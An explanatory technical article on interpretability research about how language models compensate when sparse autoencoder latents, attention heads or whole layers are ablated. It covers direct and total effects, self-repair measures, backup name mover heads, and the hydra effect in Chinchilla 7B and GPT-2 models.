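# Self-repair and the hydra effect when single sparse autoencoder latents are ablated

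## How one latent is removed from a running model

When researchers switch off part of a language model while it runs, later components can change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed a layer of attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer grew in influence. They named this form of self-repair after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

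Self-repair matters to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because removing a component (*ablation*) is one of the field's standard tests. Researchers judge how much the component mattered by how much the output degrades without it. In much recent work the component is a *latent*, one unit in the hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activity into many candidate concepts. If the rest of the model compensates for a missing latent, the test underestimates that latent's importance.

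### The stream that everything adds to

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice: once from its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token position at a time. For layer $l$ at position $t$,

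$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. No layer overwrites it. A later component can cancel something that an earlier one put there, but only by adding the opposite.

Each component also computes its addition from the sum so far. Changing an early term may therefore change later ones, which is why self-repair is possible.

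The model multiplies the final sum by an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so experimenters report a logit relative to a baseline. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. In a spelling task, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average logit of the wrong letters from the logit of the right one.

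One more operation sits between the final sum and the logits. The model in *The Hydra Effect* uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{s(z)}\,G, \qquad s(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k} z_k^2}$$

$G$ is a learned matrix that stretches or shrinks each coordinate. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries, does a similar division, and then adds a learned bias. In both cases, the divisor is called the *normalization scale*. Most transformers also normalize the copy of the stream that each attention layer and MLP takes as input.

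The scale depends on every entry of $z$, so removing one contribution from the stream changes the number that divides all the others. If the scale is held fixed, every logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component, and an analyst can read off how much each component added.

### The sparse autoencoder

Single neurons in a language model rarely respond to one recognizable thing. A common hypothesis is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Researchers pick a place in the model, often the residual stream after some layer, record the vectors $x$ that occur there on a great deal of text, and train a two-step network to reproduce them:

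$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of non-negative numbers (ReLU replaces anything negative with zero). The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Entry $f_i$ is the *activation* of latent $i$ on the current token. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the latent's *decoder vector* $d_i$, which is the same on every token. An autoencoder's latents together form its *dictionary*.

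Without a sparsity constraint, such a network would use every latent all the time, so training pushes most activations to zero. The usual method adds a penalty on the sum of activations to the reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

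The reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the error term $\epsilon(x)$, so the exact account of the vector is

$$x = \sum_j f_j\,d_j + b_{dec} + \epsilon(x)$$

The reconstruction error is large enough to matter. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put it at 1 to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a tiny research model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues reported only that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer of GPT-4's residual stream with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's predictions were only as good as would be expected with about a tenth of its training compute.

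### One subtraction

An experimenter who simply swapped in $\hat{x}$ and then deleted a latent would be measuring two things at once, the missing latent and the autoencoder's own mistakes. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as one more part of the model's computation and leaving it in place. Set $f_i$ to zero, keep every other activation, keep the bias, keep $\epsilon(x)$ at the value it had, and add it all up again:

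$$x' = \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,d_j + b_{dec} + \epsilon(x) = x - f_i\,d_i$$

Ablating a latent means subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the residual stream and letting the model continue. The output is then compared with that of the *clean run*, the same model on the same input with nothing replaced. With the autoencoder's reconstruction error added back, splicing in the autoencoder changes nothing by itself, so any difference in the output comes from the subtraction.

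Every attention head and MLP in later layers then works from $x'$ or from activations that depend on it. The change also reaches later token positions, because their attention heads read from the altered position. Templeton and colleagues clamp the latent at one chosen position. Gao and colleagues effectively do the same, but they measure the resulting change in logits at that token and at later tokens.

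Ablation subtracts the product $f_i d_i$, so what it removes depends on both the latent's activation and its decoder vector. Chanin and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent at layer 3 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, but it does not activate on the token "short", so ablating it there subtracts zero. A different latent, which responds to forms of the word "short", carries the spelling information. Its decoder vector has only about a fifth of the first latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction (as found by a linear classifier), but it activates about five times as strongly, which roughly makes up the difference. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder vector and ablated the remainder, the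 effect disappeared. Ablating a latent therefore removes everything along its decoder vector, including information that people would not include in the latent's label.

Measuring the effect of ablation directly takes one run of the model per latent. A faster method multiplies $f_i d_i$ by the gradient of the logit with respect to $x$, which gives a linear estimate for every latent at once. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, this estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual ablation effect. Marks and colleagues found that it worked well except near the start of the network, where it underestimated the effect.

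### Zero, mean or resample

Zero is only one of the values that an experimenter can put in place of $f_i$. With a general replacement value $c$ the formula becomes

$$x' = x - (f_i - c)\,d_i$$

*Zero ablation* sets $c$ to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to the latent's average activation over some dataset. *Resample ablation* sets it to the latent's activation on another input. For instance, to test whether a unit affects the model's choice between "is" and "are", Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and give the unit the value it had on the other phrase. When they have only a single input with no natural partner, they use zero ablation.

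Zero is an odd replacement for the output of a whole attention layer, because that output is hardly ever a vector of zeros and later components would receive inputs quite unlike those they received in training. McGrath and colleagues instead substituted the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts, and had to average over them because the individual substitutions were noisy.

A latent is a different sort of unit. Take the smallest Claude dictionary: fewer than 300 active latents out of about a million means that the average latent is active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. Zero is what such a latent outputs nearly all the time. Its mean is barely above zero, and a value drawn from an unrelated text will almost always be zero as well. The three methods then nearly coincide, and zero is the simplest and has an obvious meaning: the latent behaves as it does when its concept is absent. (A deliberately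 matched pair of inputs is another matter, because there the latent may well be active on both.)

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some of these latents track properties such as a token's distance from the start of the sentence. Every token has a position, so a value of zero does not mean the property is absent, and different kinds of ablation can give different results. In some experiments, Sun and colleagues also remove more than the formula above does. They fix the residual stream's whole component along the latent's decoder direction at a constant, the decoder's bias value. This also removes whatever other latents contribute along that direction, since some of their decoder vectors partly overlap with it. Two papers that both report ablating a latent can therefore have removed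 different amounts.

Removing even a sparse latent can make $x'$ an unusual vector. If a prompt about Los Angeles activates latents for the city, the state and a local basketball team, removing only the state latent leaves a combination that ordinary text may never produce.

### What a small effect is taken to mean

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active latent and ranked the latents by their effect on how strongly the model favored "Sacramento" over "Albany". The top five were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranking by activation strength would not have found them, because the California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt and the Lakers latent the 70th. People like ablation because it seems to pick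 out the steps of the inference, though Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked.

Then they changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected completion. The Bryant and Lakers latents still ranked at the top, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. They say this makes sense because those two are not relevant to the new completion.

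A small change in output after a latent is removed shows that the model does not use that latent on that input only if later components behave roughly as they did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer in the clean run, and that some later attention heads add 1.7 more than usual when it is removed. The measured drop is 0.3, the same as for a latent that contributed 0.3 and whose removal caused no compensation. The two latents have very different *direct effects* but the same *total effect*, and plain ablation measures only the total effect.

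The worry comes from experiments that removed entire attention or MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to do at least as much harm as losing the layer's own contribution to the logits, and possibly more, since removal could also break things downstream. For most layers and prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, it did less. They warn against reading a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant. The result does not necessarily carry over to latents, because removing a layer's output usually disturbs the model far more than subtracting one decoder vector.

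McGrath and colleagues' 2023 list of open questions includes whether there is a hydra effect for features rather than for direct effects on logits. A later layer might restore the lost score for the right answer, or it might restore the missing feature itself, so that still later layers can read it from the residual stream as usual. McGrath and colleagues mention the second possibility and say that their experiments could not rule it out. Researchers can delete a latent and then check whether it reappears, but latents are an imperfect stand-in for features. A feature in this sense is a concept that the model represents, whereas a latent is a unit that may or may not match one. For example, a latent that detects words starting with S but does not fire on "short" does not match its concept, and ablating it more carefully would not fix that.

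## The direct effect and the total effect of a latent

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing how much a component adds to a logit in the clean run with how far the logit falls when they remove the component. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions of these two quantities from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with interventions.

### Three effects on one graph

Researchers treat the model as a causal graph. Each component's output at each token position is a node, and an arrow runs from every node to the later nodes that read from it. Researchers know every arrow and can overwrite any node and rerun the rest, whereas statisticians who study people or economies usually have to guess at the graph. The notation $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means overwriting node $Z$ with the value $z'$ while everything after it computes as usual.

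Let $Y$ be the logit of one token on a given prompt. The node under study, $Z$, has the value $z$ in the clean run and $z'$ under ablation. $M$ stands for all the other nodes inside the model, which have the values $m$ in the clean run and $m'$ in the ablated run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z,\, M = m')) - Y$$

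Plain ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes $Z$ but holds every other node at its clean value, so no other node can respond to the change. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps $Z$ at its clean value and gives everything after it the values from the ablated run.

Only attention heads carry information between token positions, so a component can directly affect the logits only at its own position. If the final normalization scale stays fixed, the total effect is exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

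All three quantities are changes that follow an ablation, so they are negative for a component that supports the token. Researchers also use "direct effect" for the component's contribution to the logit itself. In that usage, a latent with a direct effect of 1.2 adds 1.2 to the logit in the clean run, and zero ablation reduces its direct effect to 0.

### From decoder vector to logit

For a latent, the direct effect has a simple formula. Take latent $i$ of an autoencoder that reads the residual stream $x$ after some middle layer, and call the sum of everything that later layers add $R$. With $w_v$ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $v$, the logit is

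$$\pi_v = \frac{(x + R)^\top G\, w_v}{s}$$

where $G$ is the learned gain of the final normalization and $s$ its scale. Replace $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$, hold $R$ and $s$ at their clean values, and subtract the old logit from the new one. Everything cancels except the latent's own term, so its contribution in the clean run is

$$DE_i(v) = \frac{f_i\; d_i^\top G\, w_v}{s}$$

McGrath and colleagues derive the same expression for a whole attention layer, with the layer's output in place of $f_i d_i$. Computing logits relative to the vocabulary average requires first subtracting the average unembedding column from $w_v$. A model with LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of $d_i$'s entries from each entry. The LayerNorm bias drops out because it is the same in both runs.

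Suppose the latent's activation is 6, the product of decoder vector, gain and unembedding column is 10, and the scale is 50. The direct effect is then 6 × 10 / 50 = 1.2 logits. The 10 comes from the weights, so only the 6 and the 50 change from token to token.

### Reading a latent by the tokens it promotes

Computing the product $d_i^\top G\, w_v$ requires no text, so researchers can do it for every latent and every token in the vocabulary, and list the tokens that each latent promotes most. This is a version of the *logit lens*, a 2020 technique for converting a model's intermediate states into token scores. In 2024, Bloom and Lin suggested using it on autoencoder latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov take a latent's top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of its role.

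Normalization is a minor problem for this method. People usually pass the decoder vector through the final normalization by itself, although the real scale depends on the whole residual stream. With RMSNorm, this divides all of a latent's token scores by the same number, so the tokens keep their order but the scores are not comparable to actual logits.

A larger assumption is that the latent acts on the output directly through the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues object that unembedding a component's output treats its direct effect as the only effect that matters. They also found MLP layers that partly undo what earlier layers wrote. When this happens, even the direct effect poorly predicts what reaches the output.

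The assumption works worst in early layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, made such token lists for latents in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many were coherent. A latent passed if its top ten tokens resembled each other in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and if its scores concentrated on few tokens. Almost no latents passed in the first layers of Llama, while more than half did in the last layer. Many of the early latents were clearly related to particular input tokens, because their encoder weights lined up with those tokens' embeddings. The decoder-to-logit weights of a latent like that give a jumble of words, even if later layers depend on the latent.

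In Gemma-2, many latents pass in the first layers, fewer in the middle and more again near the end. But Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an early latent that detects the current token will also seem to predict it. A tidy list from an early layer therefore doesn't show that the latent's role is prediction.

Liu and Deng also tested their lists by ablation. They sampled 100 passing latents per layer, ran the model on the prompt where each latent activates most strongly, and subtracted the latent at the position of its peak activation. This changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 1.4 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, 0.8 in layer 20 and 7.1 in layer 40. Ablating a comparison latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of about the same length changed that logit by a median of less than 0.05.

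The design favors a large contrast because the tested latents were at their peak, the comparison latents need not have been, and the experimenters measured the change on the tested latent's own top token. Still, the lists clearly have some predictive value. The figures are total effects, and Liu and Deng don't compare them with the direct effects on the same prompts, so readers can't work out the amount of self-repair from them.

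### Effects on other token positions

A latent can also affect positions where it isn't active, although the formula always gives zero there. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with *key* vectors from that position and earlier ones, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer to find latents that affect this matching. Some latents, which they call query specialists, change the query at their own position. Ablating one typically disturbed the head's attention pattern about 100 times as much as ablating a comparison latent. Others, called key hubs, change the key at their own position so that queries from later positions match it better. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37, though the absolute changes were small, usually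 around a thousandth of a later position's attention.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an idea of how often a latent affects the answer only from earlier positions. They used a feature-importance method to pick latents that seemed relevant to simple tasks, such as naming capitals or adding numbers, and then estimated the effect of ablating each one at every position except the first. In GPT-2 and two Gemma-2 models, roughly a third of the selected latents had an effect on the answer that a linear probe reading only the final position missed. Almost all of those latents never fired at the final position, so their direct effect on the token predicted there is exactly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was about 4%, but that figure comes from only 23 cases.

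Guo and colleagues estimated these effects with the gradient shortcut. The gradient runs through all the later layers, so the estimate approximates the total effect, including the part of the later components' response that is proportional to the change. The decoder-to-logit formula is also linear, but it leaves those layers out. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The estimate is less reliable for large changes. When they pushed the residual stream along a decoder vector by five times the latent's maximum activation, it was badly off for most latents.

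Direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example with transcoder features, which resemble autoencoder latents but reconstruct an MLP's output from its input. The paper steers a model's activations toward a concept and tests whether the model detects this. It ranks features by how strongly their output weights promote the answer "Yes". Ablating the top 200 made no measurable difference to the detection rate, but ablating fewer than 200 of the features whose weights work against "Yes" cut it from 39.5% to 10.1%.

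The experimenters also copied the activations of the "Yes" features into runs without steering, and the model still reported almost nothing. Other features might have covered for the "Yes" features when those were missing, but that wouldn't explain this result.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison between direct and total effects into a measure. They studied attention heads, but the definition works for any component:

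$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which rarely raises the correct token's logit, so the head's direct effect drops to about zero. Zero-ablating a latent makes $\Delta DE$ exactly $-DE_i$.

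They then split the result by where it comes from:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta DE_h + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE_m + \Delta_{\text{norm}}$$

To calculate the two sums, the experimenter computes the direct effect of every later head and MLP before and after the ablation, using the clean normalization scale both times. The experimenter attributes any remainder to the change in scale. Apart from that last term, self-repair is the same as the indirect effect. Responses at other token positions are included in the terms for the heads that read from those positions.

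If ablating the earlier latent, which has a direct effect of 1.2, lowers the logit by only 0.4, self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8, or two-thirds of the latent's direct effect. If later heads together add 0.3 more than in the clean run and later MLPs add 0.35 more, the remaining 0.15 would come from a smaller normalization scale, which magnifies what is left of the logit.

The split gives only changes in contribution. If the MLPs add 0.35 more after the ablation, their contribution may have risen from 0.10 to 0.45, which means they support the token more than before, or from −0.50 to −0.15, which means they oppose it less. An experimenter has to look at the clean-run values to tell which happened.

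The split also attributes compensation to the component that finally writes to the logit, which may not be the one that first responded. If a middle-layer head restores the missing information and a late MLP converts it into a higher logit, the split attributes the compensation to the MLP. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that direct effects become less informative the further a component is from the unembedding, and that this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They instead measure total effects inside the altered model by changing the upstream component, then also overwriting a later unit and measuring how much the output changes.

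Expressing self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect can also mislead when the direct effect is small. Self-repair of 0.8 is two-thirds of a direct effect of 1.2, but 8,000% of a direct effect of 0.01. Rushing and Nanda found similarly extreme values for attention heads. To get usable averages for the normalization term, they kept only the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100.

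### Compensation that cancels out

An ablation also destroys whatever later components built from the latent. This creates a blind spot in the measure.

Suppose that a latent adds 1.0 to the logit directly, and that a later MLP, called a *relay*, reads the latent and adds another 0.6. Ablating the latent removes both contributions. Suppose also that an attention head then adds 0.6 that it didn't add before. The logit falls by 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and self-repair is −1.0 − (−1.0) = 0. The result would be the same for a latent that adds 1.0 directly and that no later component reads.

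If the head makes up only 0.4, the measure is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value for a helpful component "downstream breakage" and don't count it as self-repair. That label would be only partly right here, because 0.6 was lost downstream but the head made up 0.4. The formula gives compensation minus relay losses, so a value of zero doesn't rule out compensation.

Splitting the result by component helps in this example, because the MLP would show −0.6 and the head +0.6. It doesn't help if one layer contains both the relay and the compensation, or if the experimenter reports only totals.

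Ahmad and colleagues found such a mixture when they altered the one or two MLP neurons that carried about half of a true-or-false judgment in each of four models. They examined 81 later units (neurons and other directions in the weights), of which 16 passed the neurons' signal on and 52 worked against it. The ratio means little, since they had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. But both kinds clearly respond to the same upstream neurons, and their effects would offset each other in a single total.

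The direct effect leaves out whatever later layers compute from a component's output. This hardly matters for a head near the end of the model, because few layers come after it. McGrath and colleagues found that the last layers of Chinchilla 7B have barely any effect besides the direct one, while early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect. Rushing and Nanda say that their results may not extend to heads whose work doesn't appear as a direct effect.

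Latents from the middle of a model, such as the Claude 3 Sonnet latents, are much more exposed to this problem. Suppose a Kobe Bryant latent is active only on the tokens of his name, in a sentence that should end in "Sacramento". Because the name comes earlier in the sentence, the latent has no direct effect on the prediction of the final word. It contributes only through later components that carry its information to the final position. With $\Delta DE = 0$, the formula reduces to self-repair = $\Delta\text{logit}$. If this indirect path adds 2.0 to the logit and other components restore 1.5 after ablation, the logit falls by 0.5. The formula then gives −0.5, which indicates breakage even though the model has made up three-quarters of the loss.

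### Two ways to get a total effect of zero

Even where the measure works, the same number can come from quite different mechanisms. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model. A component $x$ copies the input $u$, a later component $f$ can read both, and the output is their sum:

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad x = u \text{ in the clean run}$$

Ablation sets $x$ to 0. They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged, and give two:

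$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(take-over)}$$

McGrath and colleagues label the second one "self-repair", but "take-over" avoids confusion with the broader measure.

| | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, clean run | $u$ | $-u$ | 0 |
| Erasure, $x$ ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take-over, clean run | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
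| Take-over, $x$ ablated | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

In both cases $x$ has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero, so measured self-repair is $u$. Under erasure, the output never contained $u$, so an experimenter who concludes that $x$ made no difference to it is right. Under take-over, the output did contain $u$, which came from $x$ in the clean run, so the same conclusion would miss the source of the model's answer.

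Take-over doesn't require a switch. The function $f = u - x$ also adds nothing in the clean run, and it fills the gap in proportion to how much of $x$ is missing. It has the same slope as erasure, $f = -x$, so a linear response can't distinguish the two. They differ in the clean run, where $f$ is $-u$ under erasure and 0 under take-over. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensating components switch on at all, because the later units in their tests mostly responded almost linearly as they weakened the upstream signal. That response fits both erasure and take-over, but they also have evidence from the clean run. They plot one opposing unit for each of their four models, and all four were already working against the correct answer before any intervention on the upstream neurons.

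## Later attention heads that take over

Take-over is compensation in which a later component supplies what the ablated one supplied. Attention heads are well suited to this because many of them copy information from an earlier token to the current one, and ablating such a head removes only the copy. The original stays in the residual stream at the earlier token, where heads in later layers can still read it.

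### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) came across later heads taking over while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". They call this task *indirect object identification* because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56 logits.

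Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Three *name mover heads*, in the tenth and eleventh of the model's twelve layers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers passed a name's representation through a name mover's weights, that name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

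The name movers also have the largest positive direct effects on the gap between the two names. (Wang and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the direct effect, which holds all other attention heads at their clean values but lets the MLPs respond.)

To check whether they had missed any heads with the same job, they ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes the identity of the name but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name. The gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%.

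Wang and colleagues then measured direct effects again in the ablated model. Heads that had contributed little in the clean run were now the main source of the right answer. They selected eight of these and called them *backup name mover heads*. The number is somewhat arbitrary, since they took every head with an effect above 2% that had no other role in their circuit.

The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the clean run. Four act much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first "John", and the last attends to the second "John". So "backup" describes what these heads do after the ablation, not a distinct type of head.

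Take-over also accounts for only part of the recovery. GPT-2 Small has two heads that normally oppose the correct name. After the ablation, both opposed it less, and one began to support it. Ahmad and colleagues go further, arguing that the compensating heads they could test on this task were active all along, as opponents of the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports early signs of self-repair on the same task in other models, but its example is a head that weakens its opposition, which isn't take-over either.

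Backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time, because removing a backup does little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the 141 other heads of GPT-2 Small, eight of which are known backups. When it ranks the heads by the effect of ablating each alone, a known backup ranks above a head that isn't a backup 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grows once the name movers are removed raises this to 94%. A researcher who ablates latents one by one and discards those with small effects could overlook backups for the same reason.

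The 26-head circuit was incomplete even with the eight backup heads included. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, which is most of the original gap of 3.56.

### Whole layers of Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger model on factual recall when they ablated entire layers, so the backups may not be specific to GPT-2 Small or to sentences built from the 15 templates.

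In "The Hydra Effect," McGrath et al. (2023) used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset for testing methods of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, they recorded how much each attention and MLP layer of Chinchilla 7B added directly to the logit of the model's top token. They then used resample ablation on one layer at the final token position and recorded the direct effects of the later layers again, repeating this for every layer.

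When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added much more to the logit than it had in the clean run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this compensation the hydra effect. They measured it only for whole attention layers, and they list as an open question whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

The later MLP layers changed too. Many of them reduced the top token's logit less after the ablation than in the clean run. This weaker erasure raises the logit, as take-over does.

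For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct effect in the clean run. If the model compensates, prompts on which the layer contributed more should also show more compensation.

When an attention layer in the middle of the model is ablated, later layers compensate. The relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. Variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow a straight line, not how much of the loss is restored. The slope of the line gives the amount of compensation. If later layers always made up exactly a tenth of the loss, compensation would be perfectly predictable but very small.

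The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so on average the later layers didn't fully make up for the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Both figures include responses from MLPs as well as attention. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, later attention layers made up a considerable part of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been erasing before the ablation. The 92% therefore mostly measures weakened erasure, even though it comes from the paper that named the hydra effect. The 70% combines weakened erasure with take-over.

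This ablation affected only the final token, so it left the tokens of Wagner's name unchanged. An attention layer that brings "baseball" to the end of the prompt probably gets it from those tokens, and layer 20 can still read them. The same is largely true when a latent is ablated at the final position. But if researchers ablate a latent on the name itself, later heads read from the altered position, and there may be no intact copy of the information elsewhere.

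### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, an open research model, they used a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. They compared each head's average direct effect on the correct next token's logit with the average change in that logit when they ablated the head. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

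Each head had a sizable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, and an average over all tokens mostly reflects those on which the head has little effect. So Rushing and Nanda compared models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families using only the 2% of tokens on which a given head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on these tokens too.

These results combine all kinds of compensation, including take-over by later heads, weaker erasure by a small number of MLP neurons, and normalization. In Pythia-1B, attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer, so when a last-layer head is ablated, no later head or MLP exists to respond. Some last-layer heads showed self-repair anyway.

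The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "late heads get 70% of their direct effect back". When either of two heads in Pythia-410M was removed, later computation partly made up for the loss on average across 5,000 tokens. On single tokens, the repair ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

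For other heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit would fall. One of these heads had large direct effects, which suggests that the model compensated for nearly all of the head's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues had seen a similarly weak relationship for many layers. Rushing and Nanda thought this might be because removing a layer disturbs the model so much, and that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, but they did not. This gives little reason to expect that latents, which are smaller still, behave more regularly. A percentage measured on one set of heads is also a poor correction factor for the ablation effect of a particular latent on a particular token.

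### Removing retrieval heads one after another

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the Mary-and-John task to separate take-over by other heads from weakened opposition. They looked for *retrieval heads*, which fetch the right name from earlier in the sentence much as name movers do, and ranked them by direct effect. They set the strongest head's output to zero at every position, then did the same to the second strongest, and so on, keeping the earlier heads off. When a model had many such heads, they mostly removed them in larger steps.

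At each stage they balance the books:

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalization}$$

The *deficit* is the removed heads' direct contribution, and the *harm* is how much the gap between the two names shrinks. *Release* is the change in a few heads known to suppress the right name. *Backup* is the net change in every other head and MLP. The last term is the change in the final normalization scale.

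In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Backup accounted for 0.51 logits, release for 0.32, and normalization for the remaining 0.14 or so. When twenty or more heads were removed, backup was at least twice as large as release. After the largest removals, the remaining direct contributions would have favored the wrong name without repair, but the model still favored the right one on average.

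Backup pulls ahead because it has no fixed limit, while the suppressing heads can add little more once they stop taking away the 0.41 logits they took from the right answer in the clean run. Pythia-410M shows the same process in smaller steps, because Gupta and colleagues removed its first ten heads one at a time. As they did, backup rose and suppression fell, with almost no suppression left by the tenth head.

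"Backup" in this equation covers more than take-over. It also includes any MLP or unlisted head that opposed the right name in the clean run and opposes it less after the ablation, so some of the 0.51 logits may come from weakened erasure.

Compensation can also occur when components are damaged but not switched off completely. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately poor method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap between the names shrank by only 0.54.

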